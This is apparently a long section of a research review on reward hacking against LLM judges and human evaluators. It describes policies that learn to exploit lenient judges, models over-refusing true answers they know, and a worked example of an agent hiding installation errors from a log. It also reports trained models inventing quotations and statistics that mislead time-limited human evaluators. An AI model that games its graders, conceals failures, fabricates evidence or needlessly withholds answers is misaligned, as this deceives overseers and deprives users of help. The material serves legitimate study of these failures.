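A policy working near the limit of its ability gets many answers wrong, and a lenient judge might pass any of them. Hard questions alone don't create the problem. On difficult competition maths with reasoning on, the 4B model was right 64% of the time, and its gap before any self-play was only 0.09. But developers have good reason to train on questions the policy often gets wrong, because it has little to learn from questions it always answers correctly.

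The ceiling matters only if the judge is lenient. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers, it passed 13% of the wrong ones before training, and its pass rate drifted from its accuracy less than Qwen3's did. Zhou therefore proposes multiplying α by 1 − *a* before training to predict which settings are most at risk. When β is small, this product nearly equals the existing gap between pass rate and accuracy, so a developer with an answer key for some of the questions could measure the risk directly.

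Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a large gap between a judge's pass rate and the answers' accuracy on factual questions, without any training against the judge. Qwen3 8B answered 500 questions and got 23.2% right, but when the same model judged the answers, it passed 57.8%. The gap is 34.6 points because the judge passed wrong answers amounting to 38.2% of the total and failed right answers amounting to 3.6%.

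### Why an explanation helps a wrong answer pass

Tu and colleagues then also let the judge read the reasoning behind each answer. The pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from half to 86%. In one example, the question was who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then told a consistent story about a fan called Amanda Kessel. The right answer was Lisa Stelly, but the weaker judges accepted Kessel.

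Stronger judges made better use of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43.0% of the answers without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, mostly because it caught more wrong answers. It also failed 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. But when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge passed more answers after reading the reasoning.

Another of their experiments suggests that the judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. When the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3 8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61%.

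Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how an explanation changes judgments of the same answer. They showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and an answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect (29.9%), while an explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges stricter.

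The judges also rejected fewer right answers when these came with a justification (12.6%, down from 23.3%). Justifications therefore made them more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. In the deterrence condition, *d* and *f* both fell, and the difference between them shrank only from 0.19 to 0.17. It shrank much more in Zhou's experiment, where the policy had trained against the judge and *d* fell while *f* stayed steady.

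The judges sometimes accepted wrong answers to questions they could usually answer correctly. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

### Other judges and votes among them

A policy trained against one judge might learn only that judge's quirks. Zhou tested this by having judges not used in training grade the 4B policy's wrong answers from before and after self-play.

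| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Google's Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Unanimous vote of Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of the three seeds. The errors fooled every judge more often than before, including a judge three and a half times the policy's size. The increase was smallest for Llama, which suggests that part of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen and Gemma.

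Requiring several judges to agree helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the three voting judges had erred independently, they would have unanimously passed 47% of the wrong answers after self-play. They passed 55%, barely less than Llama passed alone. Zhou attributes this to each judge being more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, and proves that the same must then be true of any voting rule in which an extra pass never counts against an answer. Training the policy on the unanimous vote raised the share of wrong answers passed unanimously from 41% to 73%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten judges with typical overlap in their errors provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Better judges may gain less from voting, because the paper found more overlap among the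 most accurate judges, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more overlap among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

Using a judge from another developer still helps somewhat. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge, the gap ended at 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same test subset. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Better solvers more often wrongly accepted answers from themselves or their own model family, but they wrongly accepted answers from other families slightly less often.

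### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the maths problems and still passed most of the wrong answers to them. It was already instructed to solve each problem independently, but it had to reply with two scores and a short explanation in at most 256 tokens. Zhou then added an explicit instruction to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain. Even with this instruction, the judge passed 71.9% of the wrong answers that the policy produced after self-play on the 128-question subset.

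The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer, in a fixed form, before comparing it with the policy's answer. The judge could pass the policy's answer only if the two matched. False acceptance fell from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Of the judge's own answers, 97% were right. A Llama 3.1 8B judge improved similarly, to a false acceptance rate of 0.035. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

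Zhou attributes the earlier failure to anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer pulls the judge's own working towards it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early case in which a judge was asked to answer the question independently before grading, and in many cases made exactly the same mistake as the answer in front of it. The researchers dealt with this by generating the judge's answer separately and then showing it to the judge as a reference. Hiding the policy's answer therefore seems safer than relying on the judge to ignore it.

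Anchoring may not account for the whole improvement. In a later set of runs with Gemma, the ordinary judge again had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problems first had 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on. Some of the gain could come from having more room to do the calculations.

Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. In three runs the judge passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so the policy found no wrong answers that the judge would pass. However, the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

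Few developers seem to use it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight widely used evaluation packages and found none that makes the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem step by step with the answer it is judging already in view, an instruction much like the one that failed for Zhou. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the set-ups are public, so anyone can check them.

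### The judge's own ability as the limit

If a judge passes an answer only when it matches its own, then passing a wrong answer means that the judge has made the same mistake. It can't do this more often than it gets the question wrong, so

false acceptance ≤ 1 − *c*,

where *c* is the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou calls this the independence bound, because *c* is the judge's accuracy when the policy's answer has no influence on it. With *c* = 0.93 the limit is 0.07. The measured rate was lower still (0.012), because the judge's mistakes seldom coincided with the policy's.

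Zhou also uses the bound to detect anchoring. A judge that worked independently could pass at most 7% of wrong answers, so Zhou concludes that one passing 71.9% must be taking its answers from the policy. This inference requires *c* to be measured under the same conditions as the judging. When the 4B model answered without reasoning, it got only 21% right, which would raise the limit to 79%, above the observed 71.9%. Two independent attempts are unlikely to reach the same wrong number 72% of the time, so anchoring is still the more likely explanation, but the bound is weaker evidence for it than the 7% limit suggests.

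The bound guarantees much less when the judge is weaker than the policy. With *c* = 0.2, it would allow the judge to pass 80% of wrong answers. Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge picked its favourite, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. This involves no training, but it rewards the same kind of error. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the gap between its pass rate and the test results grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

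Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8B judge. For the 1.7B judge, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou concludes that every judge larger than 1.7B benefits, but among these only the 8B judge has figures for both methods. The 4B and 14B judges have figures only for solving first, 0.31 and 0.23.

Other experiments also show that the benefit of having a judge answer first depends on whether its answer is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had experts mark answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions, then asked judges to pick the correct answer from pairs. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer, giving it its own answer as a reference raised its agreement from 0.78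 to 0.86. On questions it got wrong, its own answer lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.16, while a reference written by an expert raised it to 0.83. In the image experiments of Cai and colleagues, answering first increased the rejection of wrong answers by only 13%, and those judges could answer only about half of the questions.

Gozel found that the remedy worked on one task and backfired on another. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs over 12 rounds, with each round building on the two highest-scoring programs. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct.

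One task was to merge time intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests because they also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge wrote its own solution first, no wrong programs scored highly in either run.

The second task was to read durations from text, and here the judge's own solution was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. Having the judge answer first increased the number of high-scoring wrong programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run the search learned to reproduce the judge's mistake. Its programs settled at 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the score of the judge's own solution, while the evaluation gave them 0.99.

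Gozel suggests a quick check beforehand: ask the judge to solve each task a few times, and run its solutions against tests it hasn't seen. Opus solved the interval task in one of three tries and never solved the duration task. The remedy may therefore have succeeded on the interval task partly because Opus happened to commit to a correct solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. These results come from four small tasks, two of which showed no effect because Sonnet wrote correct code from the start.

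### Where the effect was small or absent

Zhou's largest gaps appeared only with the policy's reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the policies were right between 76% and 88% of the time, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09 to 0.13. Switching off reasoning also makes the remedy look better than it otherwise would, because the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy only 20%, even though they were the same model in the main runs. In honesty training the policy is usually stronger than the judge, so the 1.7B judge's failure on code is the more relevant result.

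TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, is the closest of Zhou's tests to what an honesty penalty would cover. It showed no inflation, as the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were right. But the policy was already right 89% of the time, so the judge's pass rate could not have exceeded the policy's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points unless accuracy fell. The result is therefore weak evidence about factual questions that the policy often gets wrong, such as those Tu and colleagues used.

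Whether inflation appears also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the familiar inflation, with the pass rate rising by 0.16 to 0.21 and accuracy unchanged. The other two showed none. A developer who ran the training once and saw no inflation could have been lucky.

A policy that has to answer without reasoning probably makes mostly honest mistakes, so having the judge answer first may not work as well against lies. This method worked best where answers could match exactly, as numbers can, but much of what an honesty penalty has to apply to is open-ended, such as a model's account of what it did during a long task. Zhou suggests that for open-ended answers the judge could commit to a marking scheme or tests in advance, and leaves this for future work.

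## What happens to true answers the judge does not know

A judge that cannot check an answer may reject a true one. The policy then loses reward for telling the truth. Since it can avoid that loss by not answering, a penalty meant to make it honest may train it to withhold true answers that the judge cannot check.

### Which truths a judge rejects

Judges reject more correct answers when the questions are hard. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment from *Variation in Verification* (2025) in which a judge without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Lu and colleagues found that models also have more trouble checking factual recall than maths or logic.

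When a judge knows nothing about a subject, it may reject every truth about it. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) studied models that keep learning from a stream of claims, training only on those a judge approves. Many of the claims were about invented people, so the judge could not already know whether they were true. The judge had a trusted source for about half of the claims. The table shows how often two judges accepted each type of claim.

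| Type of claim | Microsoft's phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True change to a real-world fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |

Neither judge accepted any unsourced true claim about an invented person. The weaker judge also rejected a third of the sourced ones, so it was the stricter of the two. Both judges rejected most true changes to real-world facts, although the prompt told them that the source was correct.

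For unsourced claims about invented people, the judges flagged nearly all lies and all truths. The deterrence condition therefore fails at any penalty weight, and a policy loses least by making no claim.

These judges were much stricter than those in the previous section, perhaps because the prompt called them strict fact-checkers and they saw claims without any reasoning. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning, so true claims the judges rejected never entered the training data. In reinforcement learning with an honesty penalty, rejecting a true claim lowers its reward, so the policy might stop saying things it already knows.

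### Rewarding "I don't know"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

If the grader accepts an answer with probability *q*, the answer's average reward is *q*, which beats "I don't know" only when *q* is above 0.5. With a perfect grader, *q* is the chance that the answer is right, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. But if an imperfect grader usually rejects a particular true answer, giving that answer gets less reward on average than saying "I don't know".

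These payoffs are equivalent to an honesty penalty with λ = 1, since doubling them and subtracting 1 gives 1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for "I don't know". For any other λ, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A large λ can cause needless refusals even when the checker compares answers with a key. *Honesty Is a Race* trained a small model on school maths with a penalty that made answering the better choice only above 90% accuracy. The model ended up refusing even problems it had always solved before training.

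Each of Yue and Vance's runs used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three trivia collections, and about 750 other questions served as the test. The graders included:

- an answer key
- five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters and no answer key
- a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also without a key
- one of the smaller judges with the reference answer in its prompt
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand

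Each of the five smaller judges gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the researchers set the minimum probability for accepting it.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question and learned little else from it. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern a model could detect. After the policy was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

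Correct verdicts transferred little better to new questions. To measure this, the researchers asked the untrained model each new question 32 times. They then made it refuse as many questions as the trained model did, choosing those on which its 32 answers agreed least. A model that had learned from its grader which of its answers to trust would score higher than this rule.

None of the trained models clearly beat the rule. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100 and refusing everything earns 50, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and models whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 points above it, but both of these differences were within the margin of error.

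Training with these three knowledgeable graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers per hundred questions into right ones, and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a model trained on its own votes, without any information about the truth, also changed answers in both directions. With those changes subtracted, the graders' knowledge accounts for a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 answers per hundred questions, or about one.

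Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only favour answers the model already sometimes gives, and that the grader is absent when the model gets a new question. Training mostly taught the model to do in one attempt what it could already do by sampling 32 answers and taking a vote.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, agree with Yue and Vance about refusals but found more corrections. They compared a model trained to abstain with its untrained version, using a separate confidence measure to withhold the untrained model's least certain answers. When both versions refused equally often, about 84% of the trained model's refusals and 85% of the untrained model's were on questions the untrained model had got wrong. But training also corrected a net five answers for every hundred questions answered. Part of the difference may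 be because Yue and Vance subtract the changes that occur without a knowledgeable grader and penalize the policy for moving away from the untrained model.

### A doubt about a kind of question

The training questions from one collection, PopQA, included 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. A judge based on Qwen3.5 9B, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

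After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, it had correctly named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, but it no longer did so afterwards. It refused only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals in the same test. With three other judges at similar settings, Llama refused 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals. The Qwen policy refused 53% to 82% across the four judges.

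The judge also rejected right answers to questions it could answer itself. It gave Rome a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. On another dataset, TriviaQA, it could answer 67% of the questions on which it rejected a right answer from Llama, and 93% of those on which it accepted one. False rejections were therefore more likely on questions the judge could not answer.

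#### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

To test whether those 12 training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12. Each figure in the table is an average of two runs.

| Former-state answers rejected in training (of 12) | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
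| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The researchers repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of new questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. It refused under 10% of ordinary test questions in both cases.

#### Going further than the judge

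With the strictest settings, Llama refused to name between 62% and 95% of the capitals of former states that its own judge would have accepted. The payoffs may explain some of this. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states, but only 46% of its correct answers about present-day ones. If Llama treats all questions of the same kind alike, an answer about a former state earns 0.16 on average, and one about a present-day state earns 0.54. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so the best strategy is to refuse every question about former states and answer all the others. Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

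The payoffs don't explain all the results, though. When the grader rejected four of the 12 training answers, answers of that kind still earned an average reward of about 0.67, yet Llama refused 85% of them. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward didn't predict the differences between judges.

A model can sometimes get around false rejections. One learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English answers. But a model can't change what a question is about, and Egashira and colleagues point out that a checker that rejects every answer in a domain gives the model nothing to learn from there. If the model gets some reward for refusing, it can learn to refuse questions in that domain.

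#### The knowledge survives

When the researchers then prevented the trained models from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused under the four strict judges, and Qwen did so for 90%. The training had changed the models' willingness to answer and left most of their knowledge intact.

This result is awkward for honesty training because the training made the models' reports about themselves less accurate. A model that says "I don't know" about a capital it can name is misreporting its own knowledge. The refusals may not count as lies, since the experiment did not test for an intention to mislead.

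The model lost knowledge in some runs. On a third collection, NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of question, because they did not match its short reference answers. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model refusing every question. When forced to answer, those models were right on 4% of the questions, compared with 26% before training.

### Why the usual measurements miss the loss

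Developers usually track how often a model is right and how often it refuses. Neither rate shows that a model has stopped answering a category of questions, because a strict judge mostly changes which questions the model refuses. Yue and Vance compared models trained with strict judges to models trained on an answer key plus random rejections, matched to refuse equally often overall. Per hundred new questions, the strict-judge models refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, and the matched models refused 26.6. But the matched models refused far fewer questions about the capitals of former states, 50% for Llama and 19% for Qwen.

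Former states are also a small share of the questions. In the experiment with the lenient grader, rejecting the 12 answers made Llama refuse questions about the capitals of former states 85 percentage points more often, but lowered its overall score only from 74.1 to 71.4.

Adding judges did not help, because judges tend to share their errors. With a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, the two policies still refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew.

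A second lost category was questions that ask which country a place is in. Models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly at least 31 times out of 32. Models trained with matched random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Before training, Yue and Vance recommend having the judge grade the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. At strict settings, these counts ranked reasonably well the kinds of question that Llama would refuse most. At the lenient setting, Llama refused too few questions to rank the kinds, so Yue and Vance also recommend breaking down the refusals by kind after training.

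### The price of a stricter judge

A lenient judge creates the opposite problem. At their default settings, the judges accepted 62% to 87% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the policies rarely learned to refuse. The table shows Llama's results on PopQA as the researchers made the Qwen judge stricter. The untrained model scored 80.7.

| Share of answers the judge accepts | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Score | Known former-state capitals refused |
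|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| 64% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| 49% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| 37% | 38% | under 1% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

In the second row, wrong answers fell by two thirds and the score barely dropped, but Llama already refused 42% of the former-state capitals it had known. This figure varied from 10% to 68% across five runs.

The judge rejects some right answers simply because it accepts so few answers overall. If a share ρ (rho) of the answers is right and the judge accepts only a share *A* of all answers, it rejects at least 1 − *A*/ρ of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so even a perfect judge that accepted only 35% of all answers would reject 58% of the right ones. The judge's own uncertainty determines which right answers it rejects.

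Yue and Vance tried two other ways of teaching caution, and neither worked well. Prompting the judge to accept only answers it was certain of only raised its false rejections for Llama from 11.2% to 12.6%. A reward of 0.85 for "I don't know" avoided the extra loss of former-state capitals, but a lenient judge still rewarded wrong answers. With the Qwen judge, the Qwen policy refused half as often as one trained with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

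### A grader without knowledge

Correct verdicts on single answers hardly transfer, so a grader may not need the correct answers. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the grader counted that answer as correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know." The grader used no human labels and no judge.

Across six combinations of model and question collection, the resulting models scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key. They refused to give only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The vote teaches a model to answer when its answers are consistent and to refuse when they are not, which is most of what the better-informed graders taught. The vote also adds no outside opinion about which kinds of question are doubtful. Sonnet's models still scored 2.0 points higher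 than the vote's, and models whose judge saw the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher.

The vote also resembles the method in the MASK benchmark, which credits a model with a belief only if it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The vote is therefore closer to a reward for honesty than for correctness, because it favours whatever the model consistently says, even when that is wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a cutoff of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 fixed this, but finding the right cutoff requires some labelled questions.

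*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes a model towards its most common answer, right or wrong. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and each new vote during training can strengthen them. Yue and Vance took the vote only once, before training, so repeated votes could not strengthen wrong majorities.

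Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why votes can work even when they are often wrong. Errors on different questions mostly cancel out in a training update if they push the model in unrelated directions. But a judge's doubts about former states all push the model towards refusing the same kind of question, which may be why they spread. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors cancel only within each step, and that training with the answer key still gave better results.

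### Larger models, longer answers and longer training

Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements with three smaller models, and the judges' doubts transferred to them more weakly than to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Limits like this are common in the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few went beyond 32 billion parameters.

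All the training used answers only a few words long. The researchers looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate in particular categories, which left the researchers with nothing to test. Some evidence suggests that general caution carries over to longer answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on short questions learned to refuse about 30% of the questions in a long-form test, and that the trained models' long answers contained fewer claims. That study did not test whether a judge's doubt about one subject carries over in the same way.

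The doubts spread quickly. Training on 3,840 questions seen once each had about the same effect as training on 750 questions seen about five times. Longer or less constrained training could do more damage. All the main runs penalized the policy for moving away from the untrained model. Without that penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, so the finding that knowledge survives may depend on the penalty.

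Longer training might not undo the refusals either. *KARL* (2026) describes how fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and refusals can lead a model to refuse too much early in training. Once every sampled answer to a question is "I don't know", the model learns nothing more from that question under GRPO.

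## Training on approval from evaluators who lack the evidence

Most of the judges discussed so far read the whole answer and made mistakes because they knew too little. An evaluator can also make mistakes because it didn't see part of the work, like a motorist who has only the garage bill to judge a repair by.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case mathematically. A policy takes a series of actions, and a human evaluator sees only some of the results, such as the lines in a log. Different sequences of events can produce the same log, so the evaluator guesses how likely each one is and rates the work by its average value, weighted by those guesses. RLHF based on these ratings learns to reward how good the work appears. If each event always leaves the same trace in the log, the policy that scores best is the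 one whose work looks best to the evaluator.

The evaluator's overestimation error is how much the apparent value of a piece of work exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is how much it falls short. Averaging each error over everything a policy does gives two numbers, *O* and *U*.

Compared with the policy that has the highest true value, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its *O* is larger and its apparent value is higher. It shows overjustification if its *U* is smaller but its true value is lower, meaning it informs the evaluator better at the expense of the work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

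Their main theorem is that if the truly best policy is not also the one that looks best to the evaluators, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, *O* − *U* equals the apparent value minus the true value. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its *O* − *U* is larger. It must therefore have a larger *O*, a smaller *U* or both. A larger *O* with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a smaller *U* with a lower true value is overjustification. The result also covers DPO.

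Deception here means that the policy's behaviour systematically gives the evaluator false beliefs. The policy doesn't need to have beliefs, so this definition is weaker than the MASK benchmark's definition of lying, which requires a statement that contradicts the model's own belief.

#### A hidden installation error

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA, and it loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further *r* points because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

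After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver installation succeeded. An agent that stopped after installing the driver leaves exactly the same log. Let *s* be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. They value the work at

1 − *s*(5 + *r*).

An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding the failure looks better than logging it whenever

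*s* < 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, the evaluator must be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before logging the error earns more than hiding it. The table uses *r* = 1, a suspicion of 0.5 and a 50% chance that the CUDA installation succeeds.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
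| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, deceptive inflation. In a small simulation, the learned policy switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts.

The parameter *r* works like an honesty penalty that the evaluator can apply only in proportion to their suspicion. Raising it helps here because the agent has an honest option that leaves proof. Once *r* exceeds 5, logging earns more than hiding even at a suspicion of 0.5. But the evaluator also penalizes an agent that honestly stopped after the driver. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, stopping is the best choice, worth 1 point against −2.5 for an attempt. An evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 values stopping at −4.4, so training leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation anyway, with full logging that shows it hid nothing.

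Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's limited view into the learning algorithm. This found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they consider one of the three lucky. In the fourth, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings of that log can't show which behavior the evaluator would prefer. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator would believe on seeing each log.

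### Human evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real people. They distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is usually impractical to establish during training; the judgment of a person with limited time; and the automatic reward used in training, which imitates that person's judgment. A policy can exploit the automatic reward with answers that anyone would recognize as bad, which does little harm. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy's exploits would also fool people.

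Their reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One imitated the ratings of people who had judged such arguments without a time limit. The other was a general reward model that imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models.

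The programming task came from APPS, where each problem has 34 tests on average and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The model being trained was DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters. In a trial, human evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as their verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

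In the reading task, 35 freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
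|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points for the reading policy with the general reward. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in false acceptance means the wrong answers had become more convincing.

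Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators on the reading task were close to guessing from the start. After the task-specific training, they were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. Error rates increased for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, so the effect doesn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

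As a control, the researchers trained policies on correctness itself and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors persuasive.

#### How the answers misled people

Both the original and the trained reading policies invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy produced what looked like quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained policy also argued consistently for its wrong answers, while the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

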